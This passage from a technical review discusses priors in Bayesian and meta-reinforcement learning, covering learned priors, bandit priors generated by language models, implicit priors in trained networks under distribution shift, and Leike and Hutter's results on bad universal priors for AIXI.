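*Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (Zhou, Chen and Chen, 2025) applies learned priors to MDPs, using a Gaussian prior over the parameters of the optimal value function. In the paper's theory, learning only the mean of this prior becomes worthwhile after about *H*² tasks, where *H* is the number of steps in an episode. Learning the covariance too becomes worthwhile after about *N*²*H*² tasks, where *N* is the number of episodes per task. With the five steps and 200 episodes used in the paper's simulation, and ignoring constants and logarithms,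 that is 25 tasks for the mean alone and a million for both.

Since an estimated covariance may be too small, their second algorithm widens it by adding a constant to every variance. It worked with far fewer tasks than the theory requires. After no more than 200 simulated customers, Thompson sampling without a learned prior had 32 per cent higher Bayes regret than this algorithm. The algorithm also did slightly better than the supposed oracle, which Zhou and colleagues attribute partly to the widening and partly to errors in computing the oracle's prior.

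A good prior can also make results more predictable. *ParetoBandit* (2026), which studies how to route requests among language models, compared starting with a prior from a warm-up phase to starting with no prior knowledge. Under a tight budget, the standard deviation of regret across runs was 4.6 with the warm-up prior and 41.8 without it. The two versions also explored at different rates, so the prior may not account for the whole difference.

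An error left in a learned prior reduces reward in later tasks, and making each task longer doesn't necessarily help. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* analyses a sampler whose prior is a learned sequence model. The paper's bound on the loss per round includes a penalty for the model's error, and this penalty stays the same however long the task lasts.

### Priors from language models

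A designer without data from earlier tasks can ask a language model what users are likely to prefer. *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge* (Alamdari, Cao and Wilson, 2024) trained a bandit algorithm on choices simulated by a language model before it was used with real users. *Jump Start or False Start?* (Bayley, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced early regret by 14 to 20 per cent, and tests how much the benefit depends on the accuracy of the simulated choices.

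They used three surveys in which Americans chose between vaccines, immigration applicants or travel destinations. The bandit algorithm was LinUCB, a version of UCB for rewards that depend linearly on features of the user and the options. Training it on simulated choices has the same effect as giving it a Gaussian prior. Bayley and colleagues then reversed some of the simulated choices at random to see how much error the method could tolerate. For the vaccine survey and the language model GPT-4o, regret compared with a cold start was as follows:

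| Share of simulated choices reversed | Regret with 1,000 simulated choices | Regret with 10,000 simulated choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.8% lower | 11.5% lower |
| 30% | 4.2% lower | 7.5% lower |
| 40% | 2.2% lower | 3.0% lower |
| 50% | 3.9% higher | 7.8% higher |
| 70% | 7.9% higher | 32.4% higher |

Reversing half of the choices turns them into pure noise. The algorithm treats this noise as evidence that the vaccines' features hardly matter, and more simulated data strengthen that false conclusion.

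Bayley and colleagues also replaced some of the simulated choices with random ones. They concluded that this kind of error is mild because it never turned a benefit into harm, but the comparison is misleading. With two options, a random choice matches the original half the time, so replacing 70 per cent of the choices, the most they tried, reverses only about 35 per cent. The table shows that the prior still helps when that many are reversed.

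Their theory combines the prior's error and its confidence in a single number,

$$B_0 = \sqrt{(\theta_0 - \theta^*)^\top A_0\, (\theta_0 - \theta^*)}.$$

Here θ<sub>0</sub> contains the feature weights estimated from the simulated choices, and θ* contains the true weights. The matrix *A*<sub>0</sub> grows with the amount of simulated data about each feature, so an error counts for more where the prior is more confident. A prior with a small enough *B*<sub>0</sub> has a better regret guarantee than a cold start. In each survey, ranking the four language models by estimated *B*<sub>0</sub> gave the same order as ranking them by reduction in regret. But estimating *B*<sub>0</sub> required the real survey answers, which a designer facing a cold start doesn't have.

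Some priors were slightly harmful even with no choices reversed. In the travel survey, Qwen 3's simulated choices raised regret by 1.4 per cent (plus or minus 1.0) with 1,000 choices and by 2.5 per cent (plus or minus 2.6) with 10,000. Newer language models may simulate people better, but an update can also make a prior worse. Simulated choices from an earlier version of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave larger benefits than those from the version used in the main tests.

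A prior written by a language model can also omit the true hypothesis. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025), GPT-4o listed possible causes of a customer's complaint with a probability for each, and the list served as the prior for posterior sampling. If the list omits the real cause, posterior sampling has no way to correct the omission.

Despite these risks, such priors are already in use. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) describes a live system that turns the text of new comments into Beta priors. One way to limit the damage from a bad prior is to reduce its influence over time. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses a language model to predict the rewards of arms the agent didn't play, and gives these predictions less weight as real data accumulate. The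 predictions still hurt performance when the language model couldn't interpret the features.

*Structure, Not Belief* (2026) uses a language model only for the similarities between arms. It uses them to correlate the random draws for different arms and leaves the posterior unchanged, so a mistaken similarity affects exploration but not the agent's estimates of the rewards. This helped at moderate horizons, whereas adding equally accurate beliefs about the arms' values did not. The advantage of the right similarities was temporary, and the test on real data covered one dataset and one language model.

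## What happens when the prior is implicit in a trained network?

A network can learn a prior that no one has written down as a distribution. In memory-based meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), a designer trains one neural network on many tasks and then fixes its weights. After that, the network adapts to a new task only through its memory of what has happened in that task, and the distribution of training tasks acts as its prior.

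In each round of training, the designer draws a task from the training distribution, lets the network act for an episode without telling it which task it is in, and adjusts the weights to increase the network's reward. Over many tasks, this raises the average reward across the distribution. The policy with the highest average is, by definition, the Bayes-optimal policy for a prior equal to that distribution.

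A network can learn to make Bayesian predictions without having Bayes' rule programmed into it. Suppose it is trained to predict successes and failures on tasks whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Among training episodes that begin with a success, the second outcome is a success two thirds of the time, so the best prediction after one success is 0.67, the mean of Beta(2,1). Similarly, the best action after a given history is the one that earns the most reward on average across the training tasks that produce that history, and the mix of those tasks is the posterior.

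### How close trained networks come

Ortega and colleagues made this argument in 2019. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested it in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), using ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits. Each task lasted 20 steps and had a known optimal solution. They trained ten recurrent networks per task and found the networks' behaviour virtually indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agent's.

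The networks' internal workings matched those of the Bayes-optimal agent less closely. A Bayes-optimal agent that predicts coin tosses needs only the counts of heads and tails, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave it in the same state. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks often represent such sequences as different states, since training does not reward a compact memory.

Later tests found cases where the behaviour differs too. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) used a bandit with ten ordinary arms, one of which pays 5 while the others pay 1. An eleventh arm pays no more than 1, but the exact amount identifies the good arm. For example, 0.3 means the third arm. The best policy plays the eleventh arm once and the good arm from then on. RL², a standard meta-RL method that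 uses a recurrent network, learned to play the eleventh arm first but didn't consistently use its payout to choose the good arm. A similar network that was also trained to predict its next observation and reward learned the optimal policy.

The training distribution therefore acts as a prior only to the extent that training succeeds. RL² lost reward in this bandit even though its test tasks came from its training distribution, so a wrong prior can't explain the loss.

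### A prior that is hard to read or edit

A designer can make a sceptical Beta(1,3) prior uniform by changing one number, but changing a network's implicit prior usually means changing the training tasks and retraining the network.

The prior can also be difficult to identify, although Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) recovered it for simple prediction tasks in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* They had a trained transformer generate a long sequence with no initial observations, feeding each output back in as the next observation, and recorded the share of successes. Repeating this many times gives a histogram of the implicit prior. For a transformer trained on evenly spread success rates, the histogram was close to uniform. When the sequences began with 5 successes in 32 observations, it was close to Beta(6,28), the correct posterior. The method needs a network that predicts observations,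 so it doesn't directly apply to an agent like RL², which outputs actions and estimates of future reward.

The implicit prior also depends on how many training tasks the designer uses. Aswadi and colleagues trained transformers on regression tasks drawn from a Gaussian distribution. With only eight tasks, the implicit prior was concentrated on those eight. With many more, the transformer's posterior moved towards the posterior that the full Gaussian prior would give. With 32 tasks, the transformer's posterior first resembled the Gaussian one, then narrowed to the training tasks as training continued.

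An exact Bayesian agent whose prior covers only eight tasks can never learn that it is in a ninth. A network can therefore do better outside its training tasks if it only approximates Bayesian inference.

Training hardly constrains how the network updates on histories that were rare in training. Suppose its training tasks have success rates drawn from Beta(50,50), which are mostly close to one half. Twenty successes in a row occur about once in 210,000 episodes. An agent that computes the Bayesian update explicitly would raise its estimate of the success rate from 0.50 to 0.58. The network might not, because its response to such a run has almost no effect on its average score in training.

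Aswadi and colleagues found signs of this in the transformer trained on eight regression tasks. When the transformer was given data from an unfamiliar task, its apparent posterior matched neither the eight-task prior nor the Gaussian one. They couldn't tell whether the transformer really departed from both or whether their sampling method was no longer valid.

### Agents that meet unfamiliar tasks

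*On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) measures how well meta-RL agents recover when the training distribution excludes the test task. In one problem, an agent starts at the centre of a circle and must reach an unknown goal on its edge. The agent trains on goals in one quarter of the circle and is tested on goals in the other three.

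They compared RL² with two other methods. VariBAD trains a separate model to infer the task, while MAML learns starting weights that are easy to train further. RL² and VariBAD normally keep their weights fixed in a new task, but Xiong and colleagues also tested versions that continued training. A score of 0 means that the agent did no better than an untrained network, and 1 means that it matched a network trained from scratch on the test task:

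| Method | Navigation | Navigation, reward only near goal | Running at a new speed | Different robot body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL², fixed weights | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RL², continued training | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, fixed weights | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, continued training | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

With fixed weights, the agents did about as badly as untrained networks, or worse. Continued training recovered much of the lost performance, but slowly. The navigation agents could train for up to 2 million steps, or 20,000 episodes, on a single task. In most unfamiliar navigation tasks, earlier training was worse than having no prior, because RL² and VariBAD took longer to reach their best performance than networks that started from scratch.

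Even unlimited training can fail if the agent never finds a reward. When only the area near the goal gave a reward, MAML kept searching in the direction of its training goals. It found no reward to learn from, so its weights never changed, which is another case of incomplete learning. An exact Bayesian that considered only goals on the left could also fail to search on the right, but its designer could fix this by giving the rest of the circle a little prior probability.

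Always leaving the weights free to change has a drawback too. Xiong and colleagues saw VariBAD's performance dip on some familiar tasks when training continued. To avoid this, a designer has to detect when a task is unfamiliar.

A smaller shift can also matter. Kuo and colleagues trained agents to listen for a moving tiger before choosing a door. The reports of the tiger's location were 70 per cent accurate in training and 80 per cent accurate in testing. In the test, RL² had an average return of −25.56, against a near-optimal −15.94 for the network with predictive training. The shift may not explain the whole gap, because RL² had also fallen short of the optimum without any shift in the hardest version of this task.

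### Transformers that learn to sample

A different training objective produces a Thompson sampler instead of a Bayes-optimal agent. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Lee, Xie and colleagues gave a transformer data from a task and trained it to predict the optimal action, which the designer knows during training. If the transformer learns this perfectly, the probability it gives each action is the posterior probability that the action is best. Drawing an action from those probabilities is Thompson sampling, with the training distribution as the prior. The proof for MDPs requires a slight change to the training procedure.

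Lee and colleagues also bound the loss under a shift. Suppose no task is more than *C* times as likely in testing as it was in training. For *K* episodes of *H* steps with rewards between 0 and 1, expected regret is then at most of order

$$C\,H^{3/2}|S|\sqrt{|A|K},$$

ignoring logarithms. For a single test task, *C* is one divided by the task's training probability, as in the crude bridge from Bayes regret to frequentist regret. Simchowitz and colleagues' *H*² bound would cover an exact sampler of this kind as well. If the task never occurs in training, *C* is infinite and the guarantee disappears.

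The transformer did well on some tasks of this kind anyway. In one experiment, an agent had to find a hidden goal in a ten-by-ten room. Lee and colleagues trained the transformer on 80 goals and tested it on the other 20. Given data from random behaviour, which had an average return of 1.1, it achieved an average return of 61.5. An exact Bayesian with a prior over the 80 training goals would have ruled out all 20 test goals. The transformer probably succeeded because neighbouring goals require similar actions and everything else about the room stayed the same.

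Recent work covers a much wider range of tasks. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained this kind of transformer on hundreds of tasks and reported clear gains on held-out tasks over an earlier method that imitates the learning histories of other algorithms. *METTA* (2026) tested a meta-RL agent on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm problems, and reported success-rate margins of up to about 40 per cent over other methods on task families absent from training. According to *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), generalization outside the training distribution improves with larger models, longer training and more diverse experience.

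These results are good evidence that broader training helps. They don't measure how much reward the agents lose from having the wrong prior, because they compare the agents with rival methods and not with an agent trained on the test distribution.

The balance of the training tasks matters as well as their variety. *Connect the Dots* (2026), which studies language-model agents, analyses a bandit with two contexts that have different best actions. If one context is too common in training, the policy learns to prefer that context's best action regardless of the context it is in, and generalizes poorly. Sufficiently balanced training avoids this.

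Results about prediction are more reassuring. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) found that a shift in the task distribution harms predictions mainly when the network has seen few examples. These results don't fully carry over to agents, because an agent's actions affect which examples it sees, so it may not get the ones it needs, whereas a predictor receives more examples whatever it predicts.

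### Training against shifted tasks

One remedy is to prepare the network for task distributions that differ from the original. *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained a simulated four-legged robot on adversarially chosen tasks. On tasks outside the training range, the robot came much closer to optimal performance than robots trained on randomly drawn tasks.

Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, developed this idea further. If *p* is the training distribution, they look for a policy π that solves

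$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{q:\,D(p\,\|\,q)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}\sim q}\big[\text{Regret}(\pi,\text{task})\big],$$

where *D* measures the distance between distributions and ε limits the shift. In Bayesian terms, the network trains on the worst prior within a certain distance of the original. Their algorithm, DiAMetR, has four steps:

1. It trains an ordinary RL² agent on the original tasks and stores the agent's experience.
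2. From this experience, it learns a model that can generate new tasks, such as goals outside the original area.
3. It trains a second policy while an adversary shifts the task distribution towards tasks where that policy earns little. A penalty keeps the shift within ε. The algorithm repeats this step for several values of ε.
4. In the test environment, it treats the finished policies as the arms of a bandit and uses Thompson sampling to find the best one.

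A small example, based on the paper's theoretical model, shows why several values of ε are useful. A goal is hidden at one of 100 locations. In training, it is at one of ten favoured locations 99 per cent of the time. The agent searches one location per episode, at random, until it finds the goal. The best policy searches each location with a probability proportional to the square root of the chance that the goal is there. A robust policy prepares for up to 20 per cent of the tasks moving outside the favoured area. The average number of episodes needed to find the goal is then:

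| Policy | Original tasks (1% outside) | Shifted tasks (21% outside) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original tasks | 17 | 92 |
| Trained against the shift | 27 | 51 |

The robust policy nearly halves the search time after the shift but takes about 60 per cent longer on ordinary tasks. If the training tasks never had goals outside the favoured area, the ordinary policy would never search there, and its loss after a shift would be infinite.

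Ajay and colleagues tested DiAMetR on four simulated robot problems. It matched or outperformed RL², VariBAD and HyperX on the original tasks and on every shifted distribution, and its advantage grew with the size of the shift. It did well on the original tasks because it could choose a less robust policy. Always using the most robust policy reduced performance when the shift was small.

DiAMetR needs a lot of experience to select a policy. It used 250 rounds of testing, with several episodes in each. The other methods received the same amount of extra training, so the comparison was fair, but an agent that faces only one unfamiliar task has no opportunity for this testing. The task generator also learns only from the original tasks. It can place goals further away, but it may not produce the kind of change the agent later faces.

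## Can a universal prior free an agent from its choice of prior?

A designer's guess, a set of earlier tasks and a training distribution can each produce a prior that omits the true environment or gives it too little weight. One way to avoid omitting it is to give some weight to every environment that a computer program could generate. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a universal prior for prediction in 1964, and Marcus Hutter extended it to agents in 2000 in a theoretical model called AIXI. The choices that remain in defining the prior cause only a limited number of prediction errors, but they can determine everything an agent does.

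### Predicting with every program at once

Solomonoff's prior starts from a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, including one that imitates another computer. Suppose we feed such a machine *U* random bits as its program, and it prints a sequence of 0s and 1s. The prior probability of a sequence *x* is the probability that the printout begins with *x*. A particular program *p* of |*p*| bits comes up with probability 2<sup>−|p|</sup>, so

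$$M_U(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|},$$

where the sum counts only the part of each program that the machine needs to read to print *x*. Regular sequences have short programs and so get most of the weight. The length of the shortest program for a sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity, *K*.

An equivalent definition is a mixture, or weighted average, ξ of a very large class of probabilistic predictors. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short proof that a mixture does nearly as well as every predictor in it. In each round, a predictor loses −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability it gave to the bit that actually came next, so a confident correct forecast costs nothing and an even bet costs one bit. Let μ<sub>i</sub> be any predictor in the mixture and *w*(*i*) its weight. Since the mixture includes μ<sub>i</sub> with that weight, ξ(*x*) is at least *w*(*i*)μ<sub>i</sub>(*x*),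 and therefore

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \mu_i(x) \;-\; \log_2 w(i).$$

Suppose a 20-bit program prints the sequence 010101... forever. The program's weight in the mixture is only about one in a million, yet the mixture's total loss on the sequence is at most 20 bits. Each round in which the mixture gives the wrong bit the higher probability adds at least one bit to this loss, so there are at most 20 such rounds, however long the sequence runs. Such a bound holds for each sequence separately, whereas a Bayes-regret guarantee only covers an average over the prior.

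Sterkenburg points out that Solomonoff's prior still makes an assumption about the world, because it covers only computable patterns, and that this assumption is hard to evaluate. An argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, a program can always print a bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor has a log loss of at least one bit in every round. A universal predictor must therefore be incomputable, and real systems can at best approximate it.

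### What a change of machine costs a predictor

There are infinitely many universal machines, and each defines its own version of the prior. Invariance theorems limit how much the choice matters. If machine *V* can imitate machine *U* with an interpreter of *c* bits, any program for *U* also runs on *V* once the interpreter is put in front of it, so

$$K_V(x) \le K_U(x) + c.$$

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates this with the programming languages LISP and Python. The complexities that the two languages assign to a sequence differ by at most a constant, which is the same for every sequence. If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, switching machines adds at most 1,000 to the bound on prediction errors, however long the sequence is.

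A constant can still be large. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's expectation that "reasonable" choices would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of bits would hardly matter for a text as long as *War and Peace*, but it matters a great deal for short data. *LT^2C^2* (2013) notes that any given string has minimal complexity on some machine.

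Invariance also doesn't mean that all universal predictors eventually agree. If a computable process generates the data, their forecasts all converge to the true probabilities. But Sterkenburg reports that for any two universal predictors, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge with each other.

### AIXI and why the theorem does not extend to it

AIXI applies the same idea to environments that respond to actions. Its prior gives a positive weight *w*<sub>ν</sub> to every environment ν whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. These environments needn't be MDPs, since what happens next may depend on the entire history. AIXI plans with the mixture

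$$\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu$$

and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. It is, in other words, the Bayes-optimal policy for a universal prior.

AIXI's inventor hoped that its universal prior would remove the need to choose a prior. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) contrasts AIXI with Bayesian statistics, which leaves the prior open, and describes AIXI as "completely and essentially uniquely defined".

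The invariance theorem only limits the number of forecasting errors, so it doesn't show that a universal prior frees an agent from its choice of prior. A predictor's mistake in one round doesn't make later rounds any harder, but an agent can forfeit all later reward with a single action. Suppose one of two actions leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever. If the prior slightly favours the wrong action, the agent takes it and receives 0 forever.

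Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no invariance theorem for AIXI is possible. They showed that we can scale down a universal mixture and give some of the freed weight to any environment in the class. The new prior is still a universal mixture because every environment keeps a positive weight, but it can have almost any bias.

### A prior under which every policy is optimal

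Leike and Hutter's first example, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with a finite lifetime of *m* steps. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. They build a new universal machine from an ordinary one by treating the first *m* bits of each program as a list of swaps, one for each step. If the bit is 1, the environment receives the opposite of the action the agent chose; otherwise, it receives the action unchanged.

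All lists of *m* bits have the same length and therefore the same weight. The agent's beliefs are the same as if a fair coin had been tossed for each step to decide whether to swap its action. Past observations may reveal earlier tosses but don't help predict the next one. Both actions therefore have the same expected consequences at every step, so every policy is Bayes-optimal and the agent's behavior depends only on how it breaks ties.

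This result is less damaging than it sounds. The machine has to be built for a particular lifetime, and the theorem no longer holds if the agent runs longer. Universal prediction also has the same problem over so short a period. The new machine has no programs of *m* bits or fewer, so a predictor that used it would have no guarantee of making fewer than *m* errors in *m* rounds.

### A prior that enforces any policy

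The dogmatic prior is a stronger counterexample because it works for an infinite lifetime and leaves the prediction guarantee almost intact. Choose any computable policy π, however poor, and a small number ε. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, the reward is 0 from then on. The dogmatic prior corresponds to the mixture

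$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

The weights of a universal prior may add up to less than one. Once they are rescaled to add up to one, ν has a probability of 1/(1+ε), or 91 per cent if ε = 0.1.

Suppose the agent has followed π so far and has seen the history *h*. Since ν and ξ behave identically under π, both gave this history the same probability, ν(*h*) = ξ(*h*). The posterior probability of ν is therefore

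$$\frac{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)}{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon},$$

the same as at the start. No amount of obedience produces evidence against the threat.

The agent now compares its options. Let values be discounted averages of the reward per step, so that they lie between 0 and 1, and let *V* be the value that ξ predicts for continuing with π. Continuing is worth *V* under both parts of the mixture, so it is worth *V* overall. Deviating is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, which gives at most

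$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1 = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon.$$

Whenever *V* exceeds ε, following π is the only optimal action. With ε = 0.1, deviating is worth at most 0.091, so the agent follows π as long as *V* exceeds 0.1.

Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.2, another always gives 1, and π is the policy of always playing the first. If the agent's estimate for the first arm stays above 0.1, it never tries the second and gets 0.8 less than it could in every round. This is incomplete learning, but patience doesn't help as it did in the known-arm example, because the threatened punishment lasts forever and so the bound of ε/(1+ε) is the same for every discount factor.

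The change of prior would have little effect on a predictor. The dogmatic mixture ξ′ gives every history at least ε/2 times the probability that ξ gives it, so with ε = 0.1, switching from ξ to ξ′ would add at most log<sub>2</sub> 20, or about 4.3, bits to a predictor's total log loss.

Leike and Hutter show the contrast with an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. Let π be a policy that gets only every third bit right. With the dogmatic prior for π, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right, fewer than it would by guessing at random. The rewards reveal the correct bits, so the agent can learn what comes next and still output the wrong bits.

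The same agent would succeed if it looked only one step ahead. Whenever it was confident that π's next answer was wrong, it would expect almost no reward from obeying, so it would lose almost nothing by deviating.

### Is AIXI still the most intelligent agent?

The dogmatic prior undermines several results that had supported AIXI. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy and any ε > 0, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's value differs from the policy's by less than ε in every environment, even an incomputable one. They assume bounded rewards, finitely many actions and observations, and discount weights with a finite sum. AIXI then only has to imitate the policy until the remaining rewards can change the value by less than ε, which takes 44 steps if γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. If the agent's lifetime is finite, every policy, computable or not, is the only optimal one under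 some universal prior.

This matters for a measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. They took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and defined the score of a policy π as its average value under a universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi.$$

AIXI has the highest possible score if the test uses the same prior as the agent. Leike and Hutter show that its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum if the priors differ. For example, a tester can put a weight of 0.99 on an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while the best policy scores at least 0.99. Any computable policy, including one that does nothing, can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the test uses a suitable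 universal prior.

Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the prior, but it is trivial. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy has it, as long as the class of environments includes all those that AIXI considers.

Their argument starts with a rival policy that does better than π in some environment. The two policies must then choose different actions after some shared history. The class also includes an environment that reproduces this history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes the rival's. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't dominate π. This environment needs only finitely many states, so Pareto optimality is trivial for much smaller classes too.

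### Is there a natural machine?

One objection is that nobody would choose a dogmatic prior by accident, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural. Their theorems prove that bad universal priors exist but don't show that an ordinary programming language would produce one. The theorems still refute the claim that any universal prior is good enough, so AIXI's defenders have to say which machines are acceptable and why.

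The objection also doesn't cover Orseau's earlier result that AIXI fails to become optimal in the long run in some computable environments. The dogmatic prior shows how severe AIXI's lack of exploration can become.

In 2010, Müller tried to identify natural universal machines by how easily other machines can imitate them. His approach used a process that jumps at random from one universal machine to another, where jumps that need a shorter interpreter are more probable. If the share of time spent on each machine approached a stable distribution, that share would measure how natural the machine is, but Müller proved that no such distribution exists.

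Another proposal is to start from a reference machine and accept only machines that can imitate it, and that it can imitate, with a short interpreter. This rules out the indifference prior for long lifetimes, because one of the interpreters in Leike and Hutter's construction has *m* bits. But it doesn't rule out all dogmatic priors. With ε = 0.1, the dogmatic machine needs only about 4 bits to imitate the reference machine. The interpreter that lets the reference machine imitate the dogmatic one mainly has to describe the reference machine, π and ε, which takes little space if π is a simple rule such as "always take the first action". The proposal also leaves open how to choose the reference machine.

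*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests the more modest approach of judging a machine by how it encodes programs. Choosing a machine amounts to choosing an encoding, and it is easier to argue that an encoding is intuitively natural than that a machine is. This may help people agree on a prior, but their agreement wouldn't guarantee that an agent using it explores enough.

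Averaging over all universal machines doesn't remove the choice of prior either. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, studies a hyperprior, a probability distribution over these machines, and proves that the resulting mixtures are exactly the ordinary Solomonoff priors. We must still choose the weights, and every Solomonoff prior, good or bad, results from some choice of weights.

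Data can correct a predictor's poor hyperprior. Young proves that the predictor's average excess error falls to zero as it sees more sequences from the same source. The proof assumes that the predictor is given the data, so it doesn't apply to an agent that avoids the actions whose results could correct its hyperprior.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) takes another route with a theory based on algorithmic probability, counting only the predictions that hold for every choice of universal machine. This follows normal practice in algorithmic information theory, where theorems are supposed to hold for all universal machines. The same rule would not help an AIXI agent with a finite lifetime choose a policy, because for any policy there is a universal prior under which it is the only optimal one.

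Even choosing a prior may not determine how a computable approximation behaves. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, examines AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited time and memory. AIXItl follows only programs it can prove never overstate the reward they will earn. The thesis describes a machine that searches for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic before producing its normal output, and would produce an impossibly high value if it found one.

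If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, and the machine behaves exactly like the original. But arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, as Gödel showed, so AIXItl can't rule out the impossible value and never approves any program. The two machines define the same prior, yet one disables the algorithm. This "Gödel prior" causes a problem because AIXItl relies on proofs, and the thesis notes that simpler computable approximations avoid the problem.

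### What a universal prior still guarantees

AIXI does learn to predict the results of its own behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) derives this from Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which applies under any policy if the true environment is in the class. The agent's estimate of the value of its own policy therefore becomes accurate. This guarantee holds for the dogmatic agent, which correctly expects 0.2 from the first arm but never learns the value of the other arm.

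*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) overstates this result when it says that AIXI eventually behaves optimally if the true environment has a positive prior probability. The dogmatic prior is a counterexample, because it gives every environment in the class a positive probability. Meulemans and colleagues, who include Hutter, now present this prior as a notable reason why AIXI may never become optimal.

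AIXI also remains optimal relative to its own prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI achieves the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Any Bayes-optimal agent has the same kind of guarantee for its own prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but that it is a "relative theory" that depends on the choice of machine.

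A narrower prior can give a stronger guarantee. Hutter proved that a Bayes-optimal agent learns to act optimally if its prior covers only ergodic MDPs and the agent looks further and further ahead as time passes. Ergodic MDPs have no traps, so no action can permanently cut the agent off from high rewards. According to the thesis, both conditions matter. An agent whose effective horizon stays bounded can still get locked into a bad policy. And if the prior includes environments with traps, some choices of weights can make the prior dogmatic, even if the true environment has no traps.

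AIXI's prior includes every computable environment, so AIXI lacks a guarantee that a designer could get by restricting the prior to environments where mistakes are recoverable. If the true environment is not one of these, the restricted prior gives it zero probability.

A universal prior can also exclude the true environment. Meulemans and colleagues point out that AIXI is more complex to compute than any environment it considers. An environment that contains another AIXI may therefore fall outside the class AIXI considers, and the prior then has no "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the true environment zero probability. They propose a larger class for agents that model themselves and others as parts of one universe. In their theory, such agents can predict each other consistently, but the agents' prior is still defined using a fixed reference machine.

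After choosing a machine, the designer must still decide how to handle missing probability. Some programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than one. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare treating the missing part as a chance that the agent dies with treating it as complete ignorance of what comes next. A third option is to ignore it and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

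The choice can change what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the first action always pays 1, while the second has a 50 per cent chance of ending the environment each time and otherwise pays 2. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If no reward follows the end, always taking the first action is worth 1 and always taking the second is worth 2/3. If the agent rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, it treats the second action as certain to pay 2, and always taking it is worth 2.

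*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a different kind of universal agent, AIQI, which applies universal induction to predictions of future reward instead of to environments. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI comes within any chosen margin ε of optimal behaviour in the long run, the first such result for an agent without an explicit model of its environment. This guarantee doesn't limit how much reward the agent loses beforehand, when its behaviour can still depend heavily on its prior.

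## Does added exploration repair a bad prior, and at what price?

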